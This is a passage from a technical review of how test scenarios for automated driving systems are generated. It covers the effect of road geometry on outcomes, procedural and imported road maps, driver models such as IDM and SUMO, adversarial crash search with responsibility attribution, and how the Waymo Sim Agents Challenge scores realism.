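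Recent work tries to keep the precision of formal rules while filling in missing details from a better source than default values. Tu and Zhang (2025), of Purdue University, extended TARGET's approach in a tool called TrafficComposer, which takes a picture of a traffic scene along with the text. The tool extracts information from the description, detects lanes and objects in the picture, and merges the results before writing the script. A picture can show how many lanes there are and where the cars are, but not how fast they are going or what their drivers will do next.

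Finkeldei and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich focus on how the cars move. They observe that scenarios built from formal specifications are easy to control but may not be realistic enough. A specification might require one car to be in a certain lane, behind another and below the speed limit. An optimiser then calculates paths that satisfy these requirements, but nothing in the calculation makes the paths resemble human driving. The researchers therefore run the scenario again and let rule-based driver models move the cars. The rules in these models are hand-written formulas for how people accelerate, keep their distance and change lanes, not traffic laws.

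The user can choose how much of the original scenario to keep. In the closest setting, every vehicle enters at its original time, place and speed, and then the driver model takes over. Looser settings keep only the amount of traffic on each route, and the loosest keeps only the road network. Finkeldei and colleagues demonstrate the combination on roads near their campus, taken from OpenStreetMap, a free world map. They filled the roads with random traffic and picked a moment when the car in front slows down to turn right. The time to collision, meaning the time until two vehicles would touch if neither changed speed, was 2.42 seconds. To make the scenario more dangerous, an optimiser changed the following car's initial speed, which cut the time to 0.17 seconds. Running the result again with driver models raised it to 0.87 seconds, which they call a compromise between realistic and critical.

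The compromise is plausible, but they didn't compare it with real near misses. They measured realism on recorded traffic that they simulated again. In many of those scenarios, the simulated cars stayed within about ten metres of the recorded ones on average, over up to a minute of driving. This shows that the driver models can roughly reproduce ordinary traffic when they start from ordinary traffic, but not that they can make an artificial scene realistic. The simulated traffic was also often more uniform than the recorded traffic, which is a drawback if the aim is to restore the oddities of human driving. Generating a minute of traffic took about two seconds, so speed is not an obstacle.

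Another approach uses traffic law to judge the driving but not to generate the scenarios. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) tests an ADS, Autoware, in scenarios built from 100 crash reports, sampled from a US government database of 2,538 cases. The pass criteria come from the California driver's handbook, checked against the state's vehicle code.

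## How the shape of the road changes a test

An ADS can pass a test on one road and fail it on another with different geometry, even if its software and the actors stay the same. Road geometry is the measurable shape of a road: its lane widths, curves, slopes, angles and sight lines. Traffic rules don't specify this geometry, so a scenario generator has to take it from a map.

### A hedge on a bend

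Suppose the ego vehicle drives round a bend at 10 m/s (22 mph) and a pedestrian is standing in its lane further on. The ADS takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². The vehicle covers 10 metres while the ADS reacts and 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres while braking, so it needs 20 metres to stop.

A hedge runs along the inside of the bend, 1.75 metres from the path of the ego vehicle's sensors. The pedestrian comes into view only when a straight line from the sensors clears the hedge. That line is a chord of the circle on which the car is driving. If the circle has radius R, a chord of length S lies at most about S²/(8R) inside the arc. Setting this equal to the clearance m between the path and the hedge gives the sight distance:

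S = √(8 × R × m)

| | Bend with 50 m radius | Bend with 25 m radius |
|---|---|---|
| Sight distance | 26.5 m | 18.7 m |
| Stopping distance | 20 m | 20 m |
| Result | Stops 6.5 m before the pedestrian | Hits the pedestrian at 3.6 m/s |

The result depended on the bend's radius, which was chosen by whoever drew the map. The failure on the tighter bend still matters, because a careful driver slows down where the view is short, and at 9.5 m/s the ego vehicle would have stopped in time. Unlike the wider bend, the tighter one tests whether the ADS matches its speed to what it can see. A test set with only gentle bends would miss this fault, and one with only tight bends would exaggerate it.

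### Grip, timing, sensors and lanes

The bend also uses up grip. Driving round it takes a sideways acceleration of v²/R, which is 2 m/s² on the wider bend and 4 m/s² on the tighter one. The tyres share their grip between cornering and braking, and the two accelerations combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle whose long side is the total. On a wet road with a friction of 0.5, the tyres can supply about 4.9 m/s² in total. When the car starts to brake, that leaves 4.5 m/s² for braking on the wider bend but only 2.8 m/s² on the tighter one. On snow with a friction of 0.3, the car can't stay on the tighter bend at 10 m/s even if the road is empty.

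A junction's width affects whether vehicles collide. In the left turn from the first section, the ego vehicle's tail left the oncoming lane after 16 metres, or 4 seconds. If the ego vehicle has to cross another 3.5-metre lane first, its tail takes 4.4 seconds to clear the oncoming lane. An oncoming car that starts 63 metres away at 15 m/s arrives after 4.2 seconds, so it just misses the ego vehicle at the narrow junction but hits it at the wide one.

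The road also determines where objects appear in the sensors' field of view. On a bend, an object at distance S along the road lies about S/(2R) radians to one side of the direction the car is pointing. At 18.7 metres, that is 11° on the wider bend and 21° on the tighter one. A forward radar that covers 15° to each side would detect the pedestrian on the wider bend but miss them on the tighter one, even with no hedge in the way.

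Many ADSs also rely on a high-definition (HD) map, a file that contains the centre line of every lane, the connections between lanes, and the signals and crosswalks. Apollo's planning module has separate routines for situations such as stop signs and traffic lights. *Automatic Map Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhou et al., 2022) found that Apollo 7.0 treats a junction without signals or stop signs as ordinary road. If someone leaves a stop sign off the map, the test exercises a different part of the software.

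The sequence of road pieces matters too. *Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation* (2020) compared two programs that had learned to drive in simulation. One trained on 300 maps of one piece each, and the other on 100 maps of three pieces each. The second did better on new three-piece maps, although both had trained on the same number of pieces.

Human driving also seems to vary with the road. In *RoadWeaver*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) plotted speeds, accelerations and steering from ten collections of recorded driving and found different patterns on different types of road. But some of these collections cover only one type, such as German highways or German roundabouts, so the differences could partly come from how each team recorded and processed its data.

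Some testers therefore vary the road itself. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) sorts its test roads into a grid by number of turns and sharpest curvature, then colours each cell by the worst result in it, so an engineer can see at a glance which road shapes lead to bad results.

### Maps that come with the simulator

The easiest source of roads is a map already built for the simulator. Its lane data and scenery match, and other researchers can repeat the test on the same roads. But the test can include only the bends and junctions that the map's designers chose. Even the eight CARLA maps that Deng and colleagues used contain a small collection of road shapes.

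Peralta and Qin (2024), in *Exploring Flexible Scenario Generation in Godot Simulator*, point out that the simulators CARLA and AirSim have no built-in way to vary the roads flexibly. A developer has to rebuild and recompile the map by hand for each change, so any guarantee about the ADS holds only on certain maps.

Peralta and Qin's own program traces the outline of a road in a picture, fits a smooth curve to it and bends the curve with small waves to create variants. Using the same notation as LawBreaker, they require the distortion to stay below 10 everywhere. This keeps the new road near the old one but doesn't ensure that anyone could drive on it. If the unit is metres, a wave 2 metres high and 20 metres long easily satisfies the condition, yet its sharpest bend has a radius of about 5 metres, close to the tightest turn an ordinary car can make. Shadows from trees can also spoil the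 outline, and they had to adjust the detection by hand for each picture.

### Roads assembled by a program

Procedural generation replaces the map designer with a program that assembles roads according to rules. *ROADGEN* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses eight kinds of component: straight road, curve, change in the number of lanes, fork, T-junction, crossroads, U-shaped road and roundabout. Each has adjustable dimensions such as length and lane width. The researchers wrote 242 templates for different numbers of lanes and types of lane markings.

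RoadGen starts with one of the templates it has used least and gives it dimensions within permitted ranges. It then attaches another little-used template to an open end. If the new piece would overlap the existing road, it tries a different one. It continues until the network has the requested number of pieces or no open ends remain, then converts the network into an HD map and a 3D scene.

Yang and colleagues ran RoadGen for 24 hours at each of five network sizes, from four to eight pieces, and compared it with a program that chose pieces at random. RoadGen produced between 400 and 580 distinct networks per size, only 3.9% more than the random program on average. It took an average of 1.24 hours to use every template, compared with 7.75 hours for the random program. The team sampled about 200 networks of each size, and 92 to 96% of them compiled into 3D scenes. The rest failed because some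 U-shaped roads curved too sharply. Apollo 8.0 could plan routes on every map that compiled.

These results show that the roads are varied and that the files work. Yang and colleagues didn't compare the roads with real ones or count Apollo's driving failures. Their definition of "distinct" also ignores the dimensions of the road pieces, which decided the outcome in the hedge example. Two networks count as duplicates if every piece in each has the same types of neighbours as a piece in the other. If the only difference between two networks is that one has a 50-metre bend where the other has a 25-metre bend, RoadGen deletes one of them, even though the ADS might pass on the first and fail on the second.

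Li and colleagues' generator, RoadWeaver, learns its street layouts from about 58,000 samples of OpenStreetMap data, covering 144 cities. It first produces a skeleton of main roads, then grows side streets from it and finally adds lanes. Li and colleagues compared it with RoadGen, with the block-based generator in the simulator MetaDrive, and with HDMapGen, an earlier generator that also learns from existing maps:

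| Generator | Dead ends | Points that lie on a loop | Gap between lane ends that should meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive | 43.0% | 50.5% | 8.17 m |
| HDMapGen | 42.9% | 46.5% | 4.32 m |
| RoadGen | 12.8% | 0.0% | 4.80 m |
| RoadWeaver | 10.7% | 85.2% | 0.24 m |

A gap of 4 metres is wider than a lane, so an ADS following the map would reach a break where its lane continues somewhere else. The figure for RoadGen is surprising because Apollo planned routes on its maps without trouble, and the way Li and colleagues measured the maps may partly explain it. RoadGen's networks branch like a tree, without loops, because it attaches each new piece at one open end and never joins two open ends. An ADS that misses a turn there can't go round the block, so a tester can't see whether it would find another way.

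Li and colleagues compared the generators with each other, not with the cities in the training data. They counted more loops as better, although real suburbs with many cul-de-sacs have few loops. They imported 100 generated maps into a simulator, whose route planner found a path in 98.7% of 1,000 attempts, but they did not have an ADS drive on the maps.

### Networks of controlled difficulty

In *Complexity controllable road network generation for virtual testing of autonomous driving* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues build artificial road networks from pieces of a real one. They analysed OpenStreetMap data for the area within the ring expressway of Xi'an in China, which has 11,665 crossroads and 21,078 merges, forks and T-junctions. They grouped these by type and gave each type its most typical angles. At a T-junction between trunk roads, for example, the side road makes angles of about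 81° and 101° with the main road, whereas the roads at every T-junction in RoadGen meet at right angles.

The lengths come from test and design requirements, not from Xi'an. Each approach to a junction must be long enough for the ego vehicle to reach its test speed and hold it for two seconds. It must also be at least as long as the stopping sight distance in the Chinese design standard, which is 75 metres for trunk roads, 40 for feeder roads and 20 for internal roads. The calculation doesn't include hedges or buildings, so the view along a 75-metre approach may be shorter than 75 metres.

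Zhu and colleagues score each junction by the number of points where paths merge, separate or cross. A large crossroads has 8 merging, 8 separating and 36 crossing points, for a score of 52. An optimiser fits 8 to 22 road pieces closely together, without overlaps, to form a network. The team generated 4,500 networks at 15 levels of complexity and ran 100,000 drives per level. On more complex networks, the virtual car spent more time accelerating or braking uncomfortably (correlation with complexity 0.838) and drove more slowly on average (−0.886).

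Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that their score measures difficulty, but both correlations have simpler explanations. The distance driven also rose with complexity (correlation 0.992), and a longer drive leaves more time for discomfort. The test itself partly determined the speeds by prescribing 80 km/h on expressways, 60 on trunk roads, 40 on feeder roads and 20 on internal roads, so adding slow roads to the network lowers the average speed however well the car drives. However, discomfort rose sharply above a score of about 260, which distance alone doesn't explain.

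The researchers also report that the angles and lengths in their networks differ from the intended values by only about 1.5%. But the intended angles are typical values for each type of junction, so this shows that the program can reproduce a typical junction, not that it can reproduce the variety of junctions in Xi'an. They acknowledge that simplifying the real roads into straight lines loses their curvature and any sudden changes in lane width. The program adds the bends in the finished networks as connecting curves. Roundabouts and interchanges are missing.

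### Roads designed around a sensor's weak spots

Ponn, Lanz and Diermeyer (2020), in *Automatic Generation of Road Geometries to Create Challenging Scenarios for Automated Vehicles*, start from the car instead of the road. They use a grid of points in front of the ego vehicle, each with a probability P that its sensors would detect another car there. A search algorithm then finds the path on which a slower car could come closer while remaining as hard to detect as possible. A step of length d has the cost

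d × (k + P)/(k + 1),

where a small k makes the search accept a detour to stay in the sensors' weak spots. From a starting point about 300 metres ahead, the path was 308 metres long with k = 0.5 and 344 metres long with k = 0.1.

This path describes how the slower car moves as seen from the ego vehicle. Ponn and colleagues then calculate a motorway that would produce it if the ego vehicle drove at 130 km/h and the slower car at 80 km/h. They take their limits from German design standards, which require a curve radius of at least 720 metres for the type of motorway they chose. In their example, the slower car briefly left the permitted road about 400 metres along, so the worst approach isn't quite possible on a motorway that meets the standard.

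The method can find road shapes that people would be unlikely to think of, and testers can use it without a simulation model of the whole ADS. But Ponn and colleagues didn't run the resulting scenario, so we don't know whether it causes a failure. Their sensor models also barely depend on height, so the search won't favor roads that hide a car behind a crest.

### Importing real roads

Testers can import real roads instead of inventing them. OpenStreetMap has plenty, but it stores each road as a chain of points along its centre, with labels for its class, its direction and sometimes its number of lanes. OpenDRIVE, a widely used format for simulators, describes a road in far more detail, with a reference line made of short curves, a height profile along that line, lane boundaries measured sideways from it, and links to neighbouring roads. Whoever converts the map has to find or guess the missing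 details.

In *Automated Digital Twin Construction for Highway Scenarios Using LiDAR Point Clouds*, Zhao, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured the missing details with a lidar on the roof of a car. Their program divides the drive into stretches of about 100 metres, fits a curve to the left edge of the road in each stretch and adds the height. It then sorts the detected lane markings into boundaries. The lidar records only the road the car drives on, so the program takes the slip roads from OpenStreetMap. If OpenStreetMap has no lane count for a road, the program assumes three lanes for a motorway, two for other major roads and one for the rest.

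The resulting maps opened in several simulation tools without manual changes. On six stretches of highway, the typical sideways error (root mean square) averaged 0.60 metres for the road edges and 0.88 metres for the lane boundaries. A car 1.85 metres wide in the middle of a 3.75-metre lane has 0.95 metres to spare on each side, so with an error of 0.88 metres, an ADS could drive exactly in the middle of the mapped lane and almost touch the real line.

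The true errors may be larger. Zhao and colleagues built the maps from a lidar survey and then compared them with that same survey, so the comparison can't reveal errors in the survey. It also doesn't cover the slip roads, because they had no measurements for them.

Errors of this size can change the result of a test. If a map puts the hedge from the earlier example 0.88 metres too close to the car's path, the sight distance on the 50-metre bend drops from 26.5 to 18.6 metres, and the ADS fails a test that it would pass on the real road. The effect is this large because the hedge is so close to the car's path. On a fast, open highway, the same error would matter less for sight distance but more for staying in the lane. Zhao and colleagues' maps contain no hedges, so testers would have to add them to study sight lines.

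### The same software on real and artificial roads

The most direct way to find out whether artificial roads are good enough is to run the same ADS on them and on replicas of real roads, then compare the failures. Such experiments are rare. Tang and colleagues came closest when they ran Apollo 7.0 on a replica of part of San Francisco with 91 junctions, then on three generated maps with eight junctions each.

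Their program, Feat2Map, describes a junction by the number of roads that meet there, the angles between them, the type of traffic control and whether there are crosswalks. The San Francisco map has junctions of three or four roads, with signals or stop signs, and with or without crosswalks. The program builds one junction for each of the eight combinations, choosing the angles at random within the range found in San Francisco, and places the junctions on a grid.

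Apollo executed 8,275 lines of its planning code on the San Francisco map and between 8,205 and 8,238 on the generated ones. It also went through the same sequences of driving stages, such as approaching a stop sign, stopping and crossing. The extra code executed on the San Francisco map handled mistakes in the map file, such as crosswalks without an identification number. Testing on eight junctions therefore ran almost as much of the planning code as testing on 91 junctions.

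This result is useful for saving computing time, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of road produce the same failures. An ADS can run the same braking code on a 50-metre bend and a 25-metre bend and stop in time on only one. Tang and colleagues' setup made such failures unlikely because there were no other road users, the traffic lights were always green, and Apollo received its position and surroundings as ready-made data.

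The shorter maps also change the proportions of junction types, because Feat2Map removes the duplicates that show how common each type is. Signals control 88 of the 91 junctions on the San Francisco map, but only half of those on the generated map that Tang and colleagues describe in detail. To estimate risk from the generated map, a developer would have to give each run at a stop sign a weight of (3/91)/0.5, or about one fifteenth, assuming that cars pass through all the junctions equally often.

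Other evidence comes from programs that learn to drive by trial and error. *MetaDrive* (2021) trained them on increasing numbers of artificial maps assembled from blocks of road. With more maps, the programs succeeded more often on unfamiliar artificial maps, but not on 100 real scenarios recorded by Waymo. In another experiment, each program trained on 100 scenarios, of which anywhere from none to all were real. Programs did better on the real test when more of their training scenarios were real. *TrafficGen* (2022), which used the same simulator, also found that programs trained on artificial maps did very badly on real scenarios.

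The artificial scenarios evidently lacked something important, but it may not have been the shape of real roads. In MetaDrive's artificial scenarios, a rule-based driver model moved the other cars, so they reacted to the program under training. The real scenarios used log replay, in which the other cars don't react, so a program that had learned to expect other drivers to brake would do badly on any road. None of these studies isolated the effect of the road, which would require keeping the actors and their behavior the same, changing only the map, and counting the failures of one finished ADS.

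### Shapes that the local map lacks

A tester could object that artificial roads don't need to resemble local ones, because their purpose is to provide shapes that the local map lacks. Tang and colleagues used Feat2Map to generate a junction where five roads meet at equal angles of 72°. A city with a regular street grid may have no such junction, so an ADS developed there would first encounter one when the service expanded. Real maps also contain long stretches of uneventful road. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, passing the same number of road elements took 32.4% less driving on the generated networks than on the real roads of Xi'an.

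The objection is right about finding faults. If the ADS turns into the wrong exit at an artificial five-way junction, its developers can fix the fault before the car meets a real one. But the failure adds nothing to the estimated crash rate of a service whose area has no such junction, because the failure's frequency f in the risk sum from the first section is zero.

It is much easier to find out how often a road shape occurs than how often drivers behave in a certain way. A tester can search OpenStreetMap for every five-way junction in the service area in an afternoon, but counting the drivers who hesitate there would require cameras and long observation. The tester must still weight each junction by how often the ADS will drive through it, since one on a busy route can matter more than ten on quiet streets.

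Design standards are a less reliable guide to which road shapes exist. Zhu and colleagues found that some real roads in Xi'an were shorter and had more closely spaced junctions than their generator allowed, because those roads didn't follow the standards and test requirements built into it. A generator that keeps strictly to the standards would leave out such roads. A map search would find them, along with any 25-metre bends, but someone would still have to check for hedges.

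## How the other road users are made to move

After choosing the road, the tester has to decide how the actors move. In the left turn from the first section, whether the same early start ended in a crash depended only on whether the oncoming car braked. Testers can script an actor's path, compute its movements from a formula, use a search to steer it towards a crash, or train a model to imitate recorded drivers.

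### Scripted paths and triggers

For a scripted actor, the tester supplies waypoints (positions the actor must pass through), a speed for each stretch and usually a trigger (a condition that starts the movement, such as "the ego vehicle is within 40 metres"). The simulator then moves the actor from point to point. Anyone can read the script and repeat the test. A script is enough when the actor's behaviour doesn't depend on the ego vehicle, such as when a car ahead brakes hard.

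Scripts work badly for a cut-in, where a car from the next lane moves in front of the ego vehicle. A tester might script the actor to arrive 5 metres ahead of the ego vehicle after four seconds, assuming that the ego vehicle drives at 15 m/s. If the ADS drives at 13 m/s instead, the ego vehicle is 8 metres further back, and the 13-metre gap leaves little to test. If it drives at 17 m/s, the actor swerves into its side. Triggering the cut-in at a set distance corrects the start of the manoeuvre but not the rest. If the swerve takes three seconds and the ADS brakes at 2 m/s² during it, the ego vehicle ends up 9 metres behind its planned position.

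In *A Driver-Vehicle Model for ADS Scenario-Based Testing*, Queiroz, Sharma and colleagues (2024) examined 18 typical situations before a crash between two vehicles, taken from a catalogue by the US road-safety agency NHTSA. They judged that testers could practically write only four of them with fixed trajectories. In the other 14, the actor has to adapt its path or speed to the ego vehicle, as when a parked car pulls out just ahead of it. The researchers had an interest in this result because they were proposing an alternative, but the cut-in calculation applies to any fixed script.

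Their alternative is a behavior tree, a set of conditions and manoeuvres that the program goes through each time it plans. For a cut-in, the tree checks whether four seconds have passed and whether the gap is about 5 metres. If both are true, the actor starts to change lanes, aiming to end up 5 metres ahead and 3 m/s slower. Otherwise it stays in its lane. A planner then draws many candidate paths, discards those that a real car couldn't drive or that end in a collision, and picks the smoothest and safest of the rest. To get a reckless driver, the tester switches off the collision check.

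The actors behaved as intended in 17 of the 18 situations. However, somebody still has to think of each mistake and write it into the tree.

### A formula for keeping distance

A rule-based driver model needs no script for each scenario. The most common one in this field is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000. It takes the actor's speed and the distance and speed of the vehicle in front, and returns an acceleration:

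dv/dt = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

s* = s₀ + v × T + v × Δv / (2√(a × b))

- v is the actor's speed, and v₀ is the speed it would choose on an empty road.
- s is the gap to the vehicle in front, and s* is the gap the actor wants.
- Δv is how fast the actor is closing in on that vehicle.
- a is the actor's strongest acceleration, and b is the braking it finds comfortable.
- T is the time gap it keeps, and s₀ is the gap it leaves when standing still.
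- δ sets how early the acceleration fades as the actor approaches v₀. The usual value is 4.

On an empty road, the last term of the first equation is zero, and the actor accelerates until it reaches v₀. When the actual gap is shorter than the desired one, the last term exceeds 1 and the actor brakes.

Suppose an actor is driving at its desired speed of 15 m/s and comes up behind the ego vehicle, which is 35 metres ahead and doing 10 m/s. Let a and b both be 2 m/s², T 1.5 seconds and s₀ 2 metres. The desired gap is

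s* = 2 + 15 × 1.5 + 15 × 5 / (2 × 2) = 43.25 metres,

and the response is

dv/dt = 2 × [1 − 1 − (43.25/35)²] ≈ −3.1 m/s².

That is moderate braking, as an attentive driver might do. With half the gap, the formula gives four times the braking, 12.2 m/s². Tyres can't deliver that much on a dry road, so the simulator has to cap it.

The formula has no reaction time. A driver who looks at a phone for two seconds in this situation closes 10 of the 35 metres, and then needs to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 3.1. An IDM actor does this only if the tester deliberately withholds its inputs for two seconds. The formula also covers only speed, and simulators usually steer the actor exactly along the centre of its lane, so it doesn't drift towards a cyclist. The actor also doesn't hesitate by rolling forward, stopping and then going after all, because nothing in the formula represents uncertainty.

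An actor controlled by the IDM also reacts only to the vehicle in front. In the left turn from the first section, the ego vehicle's nose enters the oncoming lane after about 2.4 seconds. If the simulator counts it as the vehicle in front only from then on, the oncoming actor is still travelling at 15 m/s with about 17 metres left. The formula then gives a deceleration of more than 40 m/s². If braking is capped at what a dry road allows, the actor just avoids the crash. An attentive person would have seen the ego vehicle set off and slowed down earlier and more gently. A tester who judges the ADS by how hard it makes others brake would therefore record an emergency stop that a human driver wouldn't have needed.

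An IDM actor makes room for whatever is in front of it but ignores a car approaching from the side, which may be why researchers describe the IDM in opposite ways. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) calls such actors overly accommodating, while *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) calls them uncooperative at junctions.

Rule-based actors can differ from one another. SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, uses a different car-following formula by default, the Krauss model, which includes a reaction time and a factor for imperfect driving. In *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators*, Liang (2025) randomized these values for each vehicle, along with the gap it leaves when stopped and its delay in setting off. This makes some vehicles slow to start and others follow closely, but Liang notes that SUMO can't simulate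 drivers who inch forward to signal that they want to go, swerve around an obstacle or make a three-point turn. SUMO's pedestrians stay on sidewalks and crossings, so they never jaywalk.

### Actors that look for a crash

Rule-based actors mostly avoid dangerous situations, so a tester may run thousands of scenarios with them and find no failures. A search can make the actors more dangerous. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) notes that earlier search-based methods typically score a scenario by how close it came to a collision, for instance by the distance between two vehicles.

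*SCENORITA* (Huai, Almanee and colleagues, 2023) describes such a search for Apollo. Each actor has nine attributes, including its type, size, speed, starting point and destination. The program computes each actor's path through the map, runs the scenario and scores the actor by its shortest distance from the ego vehicle during the run. It then breeds new actors from the best ones, much as LawBreaker does with whole test cases. The actors' movements are set before the run starts, so they don't respond to Apollo.

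In 79,051 runs on four Californian maps, the search found 1,146 distinct violations, compared with 7 and 37 for two older tools. The gap is partly because Huai and colleagues also counted speeding, hard braking, fast acceleration and slow lane changes, which the older tools didn't check for. Their search kept the actors within plausible limits. For example, a moving pedestrian travels at between 4.5 and 10.5 km/h, which excludes sprinters and also slow walkers.

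A test can be unfair even when every vehicle moves at a plausible speed. Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 15 m/s and an actor cuts in ahead of it at 10 m/s. A driver who takes one second to react closes 5 metres of the gap before braking, then another 5²/(2 × 6) = 2.1 metres while braking at 6 m/s² to match the actor's speed. This driver therefore needs a gap of about 7.1 metres to avoid a crash. If the ADS collides when the actor cuts in 8 metres ahead, it did worse than this driver, but a collision at 5 metres shows very little because the driver would have crashed too.

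A search that rewards closeness scores the avoidable collision and the unavoidable one equally. It is also more likely to find the unavoidable one, because that cut-in causes a crash with almost any ADS, while the other causes one only if the ADS makes a mistake. The search therefore tends to fill the results with crashes that no driver could have prevented.

Researchers deal with this by deciding after each crash whether it counts against the ADS. Huai and colleagues excuse the ego vehicle if another vehicle hits it from behind or if the other vehicle was crossing a lane boundary at the time. This rule is quick to check, but it excuses the ego vehicle in every cut-in, including the one at 8 metres. It could also excuse an ADS that is hit from behind after stopping for no reason, although their separate check for hard braking would detect this if the ego vehicle braked at more than 4 m/s².

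Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, use a reference driver instead. UN regulation R157, on automated driving, describes a "careful and competent" human driver, and researchers have turned that description into formulas for when and how hard such a driver brakes. Xiao and colleagues put this reference driver in the ego vehicle's place and attribute the crash to the ADS if the reference driver would have avoided it. This isn't the same as legal fault, because when another actor breaks the law by running a red light, the crash still counts against the ADS if the reference driver would have stopped in time.

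They also built this test into the search. Their program, CARS, keeps checking which nearby vehicle is best placed to threaten the ego vehicle, and had to switch attackers in 12 to 16% of runs. It starts from a learned model of how vehicles move and trains the attacker by trial and error to cause crashes that the reference driver would have avoided. They tested a research planner with it in urban scenes and judged the crashes by three reference models:

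| Reference model | Crashes attributed to the ADS |
|---|---|
| Fuzzy Safety Model (from R157) | 88.7% |
| Japanese careful-driver model | 79.7% |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 97.1% |
| All three agree that the crash was avoidable | 73.8% |
| All three agree that it was unavoidable | 2.2% |

In the remaining 24% of crashes, whether the crash counts as avoidable depends on which model the tester picks. Under the first model, the share of avoidable crashes was about twice as high for CARS as for the best rival generator. Some advantage was expected, because CARS is designed to produce avoidable crashes and its rivals are designed to produce crashes of any kind. For the same reason, a rival's crash count is weak evidence about the ADS.

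The share fell to 76.4% on Chinese highways and 57.5% at German roundabouts. Xiao and colleagues point out that the reference driver only brakes, which helps less where vehicles approach from the side. A real driver at a roundabout can also steer, so some of the crashes counted as unavoidable may be avoidable.

A human standard may also be too lenient, because it excuses every crash that a careful person would have had, even if an ADS could have avoided it by reacting faster. In the cut-in example, an ADS that reacts in 0.2 seconds would need only about 3 metres and could avoid the crash at 5 metres.

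### Models that learn from recordings

A learned driver model replaces hand-written rules with patterns from recorded traffic. It takes in the map and everyone's recent movements, and outputs a set of possible next moves with a probability for each. The simulator draws one move for each actor, carries it out and feeds the new positions back into the model.

SMART, which won a 2024 contest for such models, predicts movement much as a language model predicts words. It has a fixed stock of half-second movements and predicts which one each actor will make next, according to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026). Because the choice of movement is random, an actor may stop at a yellow light in one run and drive on in the next. If enough recorded drivers nudged around a parked van, the model can learn to do the same without anyone writing a rule for it.

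Learned models typically fail because small errors accumulate. When an actor drifts slightly from where a person would have driven, it reaches a position that is rare in the recordings, and the model's next prediction is worse. In one of Liang's simulations with TrafficBots, another learned model, a car left the road after half a minute and kept moving farther from it. In a simulation with SMART, cars turning left at a large junction failed to yield to oncoming traffic and caused several collisions.

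The curse of rarity also affects learned models, because the recordings they are trained on contain few serious mistakes. So a tester who wants a simulated driver to look at a phone for two seconds may still have to script it.

### How the Sim Agents Challenge scores realism

In 2023 Waymo started the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public contest for models that move simulated road users. Montali and colleagues at Waymo explain the rules. The scenes come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large public collection of short traffic recordings. Each entrant gets a map and 1.1 seconds of recorded movement for up to 128 road users, including the autonomous vehicle, and submits 32 different versions of the next eight seconds. The model must process the updated scene every tenth of a second so that the road users can respond to each other.

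It would make little sense to ask how far each simulated car ended up from the real one. A driver who turned right could just as realistically have gone straight on. The contest instead asks how probable the real outcome was according to the 32 simulated ones. It does so for nine measures:

- motion: speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration
- interaction: distance to the nearest object, collisions and time to collision
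- fit to the map: distance to the road edge and departures from the road

To score speed, for example, the scoring program sorts the simulated speeds into bins. If a quarter of them fall into the same bin as the real speed at some moment, the likelihood for that moment is 0.25. The program then averages the likelihoods on a logarithmic scale, so 0.25 at one moment and 0.04 at another give 0.1. The final score is a weighted average of the nine measures, in which collisions and road departures count double.

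On this scale, random movement scored 0.155 and a model that kept every road user at its last speed and heading scored 0.287. The winning entry, MVTE, scored 0.645. Submitting the real recording 32 times scored only 0.722, because the program doesn't require events to happen at exactly the same moment and so never assigns all the probability to the true value.

In the contest, one of Waymo's baseline models scored 0.575 when it chose new movements twice a second but only 0.338 when it did so ten times a second, because each new choice was another chance for errors to build up. Choosing only twice a second is a problem for testers, however, because an actor can then respond to the ego vehicle up to half a second late.

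Two features of the contest limit what a high score means for testing. The entrant's own model also drives the autonomous vehicle, so the score doesn't measure how the actors would respond to an unfamiliar ADS that brakes oddly or waits too long. Montali and colleagues suggest testing with separate driving software in future. They also left out road users who appear after the simulation begins, so a motorcycle hidden behind a truck at the start doesn't affect the score.

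Several entrants removed simulated futures that contained collisions, which can raise the score. But as Montali and colleagues say, distracted drivers exist, and removing collisions can also hide those that the autonomous vehicle caused.

Scores from different editions aren't comparable. In December 2023 Waymo revised how it calculates collisions and road departures, which raised most results, and the figures above already include the change. In Liang's table for the 2024 edition, MVTE has 0.730, higher than the 0.722 that a perfect copy of the recording scored in the earlier edition. SMART has the top score in that table, but Waymo has kept the leaderboard open to new entries since the first contest.

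### Under 100 parameters against eight million

Liang entered SUMO in the 2024 edition to see how well hand-written rules would perform. A program converted Waymo's lane data into SUMO's network of roads and junctions, estimated the states of traffic lights that the recording car couldn't see, and chose a likely route for each vehicle. Liang also had to add rules for situations that SUMO doesn't handle. Without them, a parked car would have driven off as soon as the simulation started, and a car waiting just past the stop line would have accelerated through the red light.

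| Model | Overall score | Motion | Interaction | Fit to the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.751 | 0.445 | 0.805 | 0.857 |
| MVTE | 0.730 | 0.450 | 0.771 | 0.838 |
| TrafficBots | 0.699 | 0.430 | 0.711 | 0.836 |
| SUMO | 0.653 | 0.329 | 0.715 | 0.759 |

SUMO scored 0.653, the lowest of the models in the table, though it slightly beat TrafficBots on interaction. It has fewer than 100 adjustable parameters, whereas this version of SMART has about eight million. SUMO's lower score for fit to the map is partly due to its map format, because each lane has a constant width and the road edges often don't line up with the real ones.

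Liang puts SUMO at 87% of SMART's realism, but this percentage makes SUMO look better than it is because the scale doesn't start at zero in practice. In the earlier edition, cars that just kept going straight ahead scored 0.287. Liang also compared the best of each model's 32 futures with the recording and found a wider gap. The simulated road users were on average 5.8 metres from their real positions with SUMO and 1.5 metres with SMART.

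Liang then let three of the models run for 60 seconds, long enough for small errors to accumulate:

| Model | Collision rate | Rate of leaving the road |
|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.35% | 2.06% |
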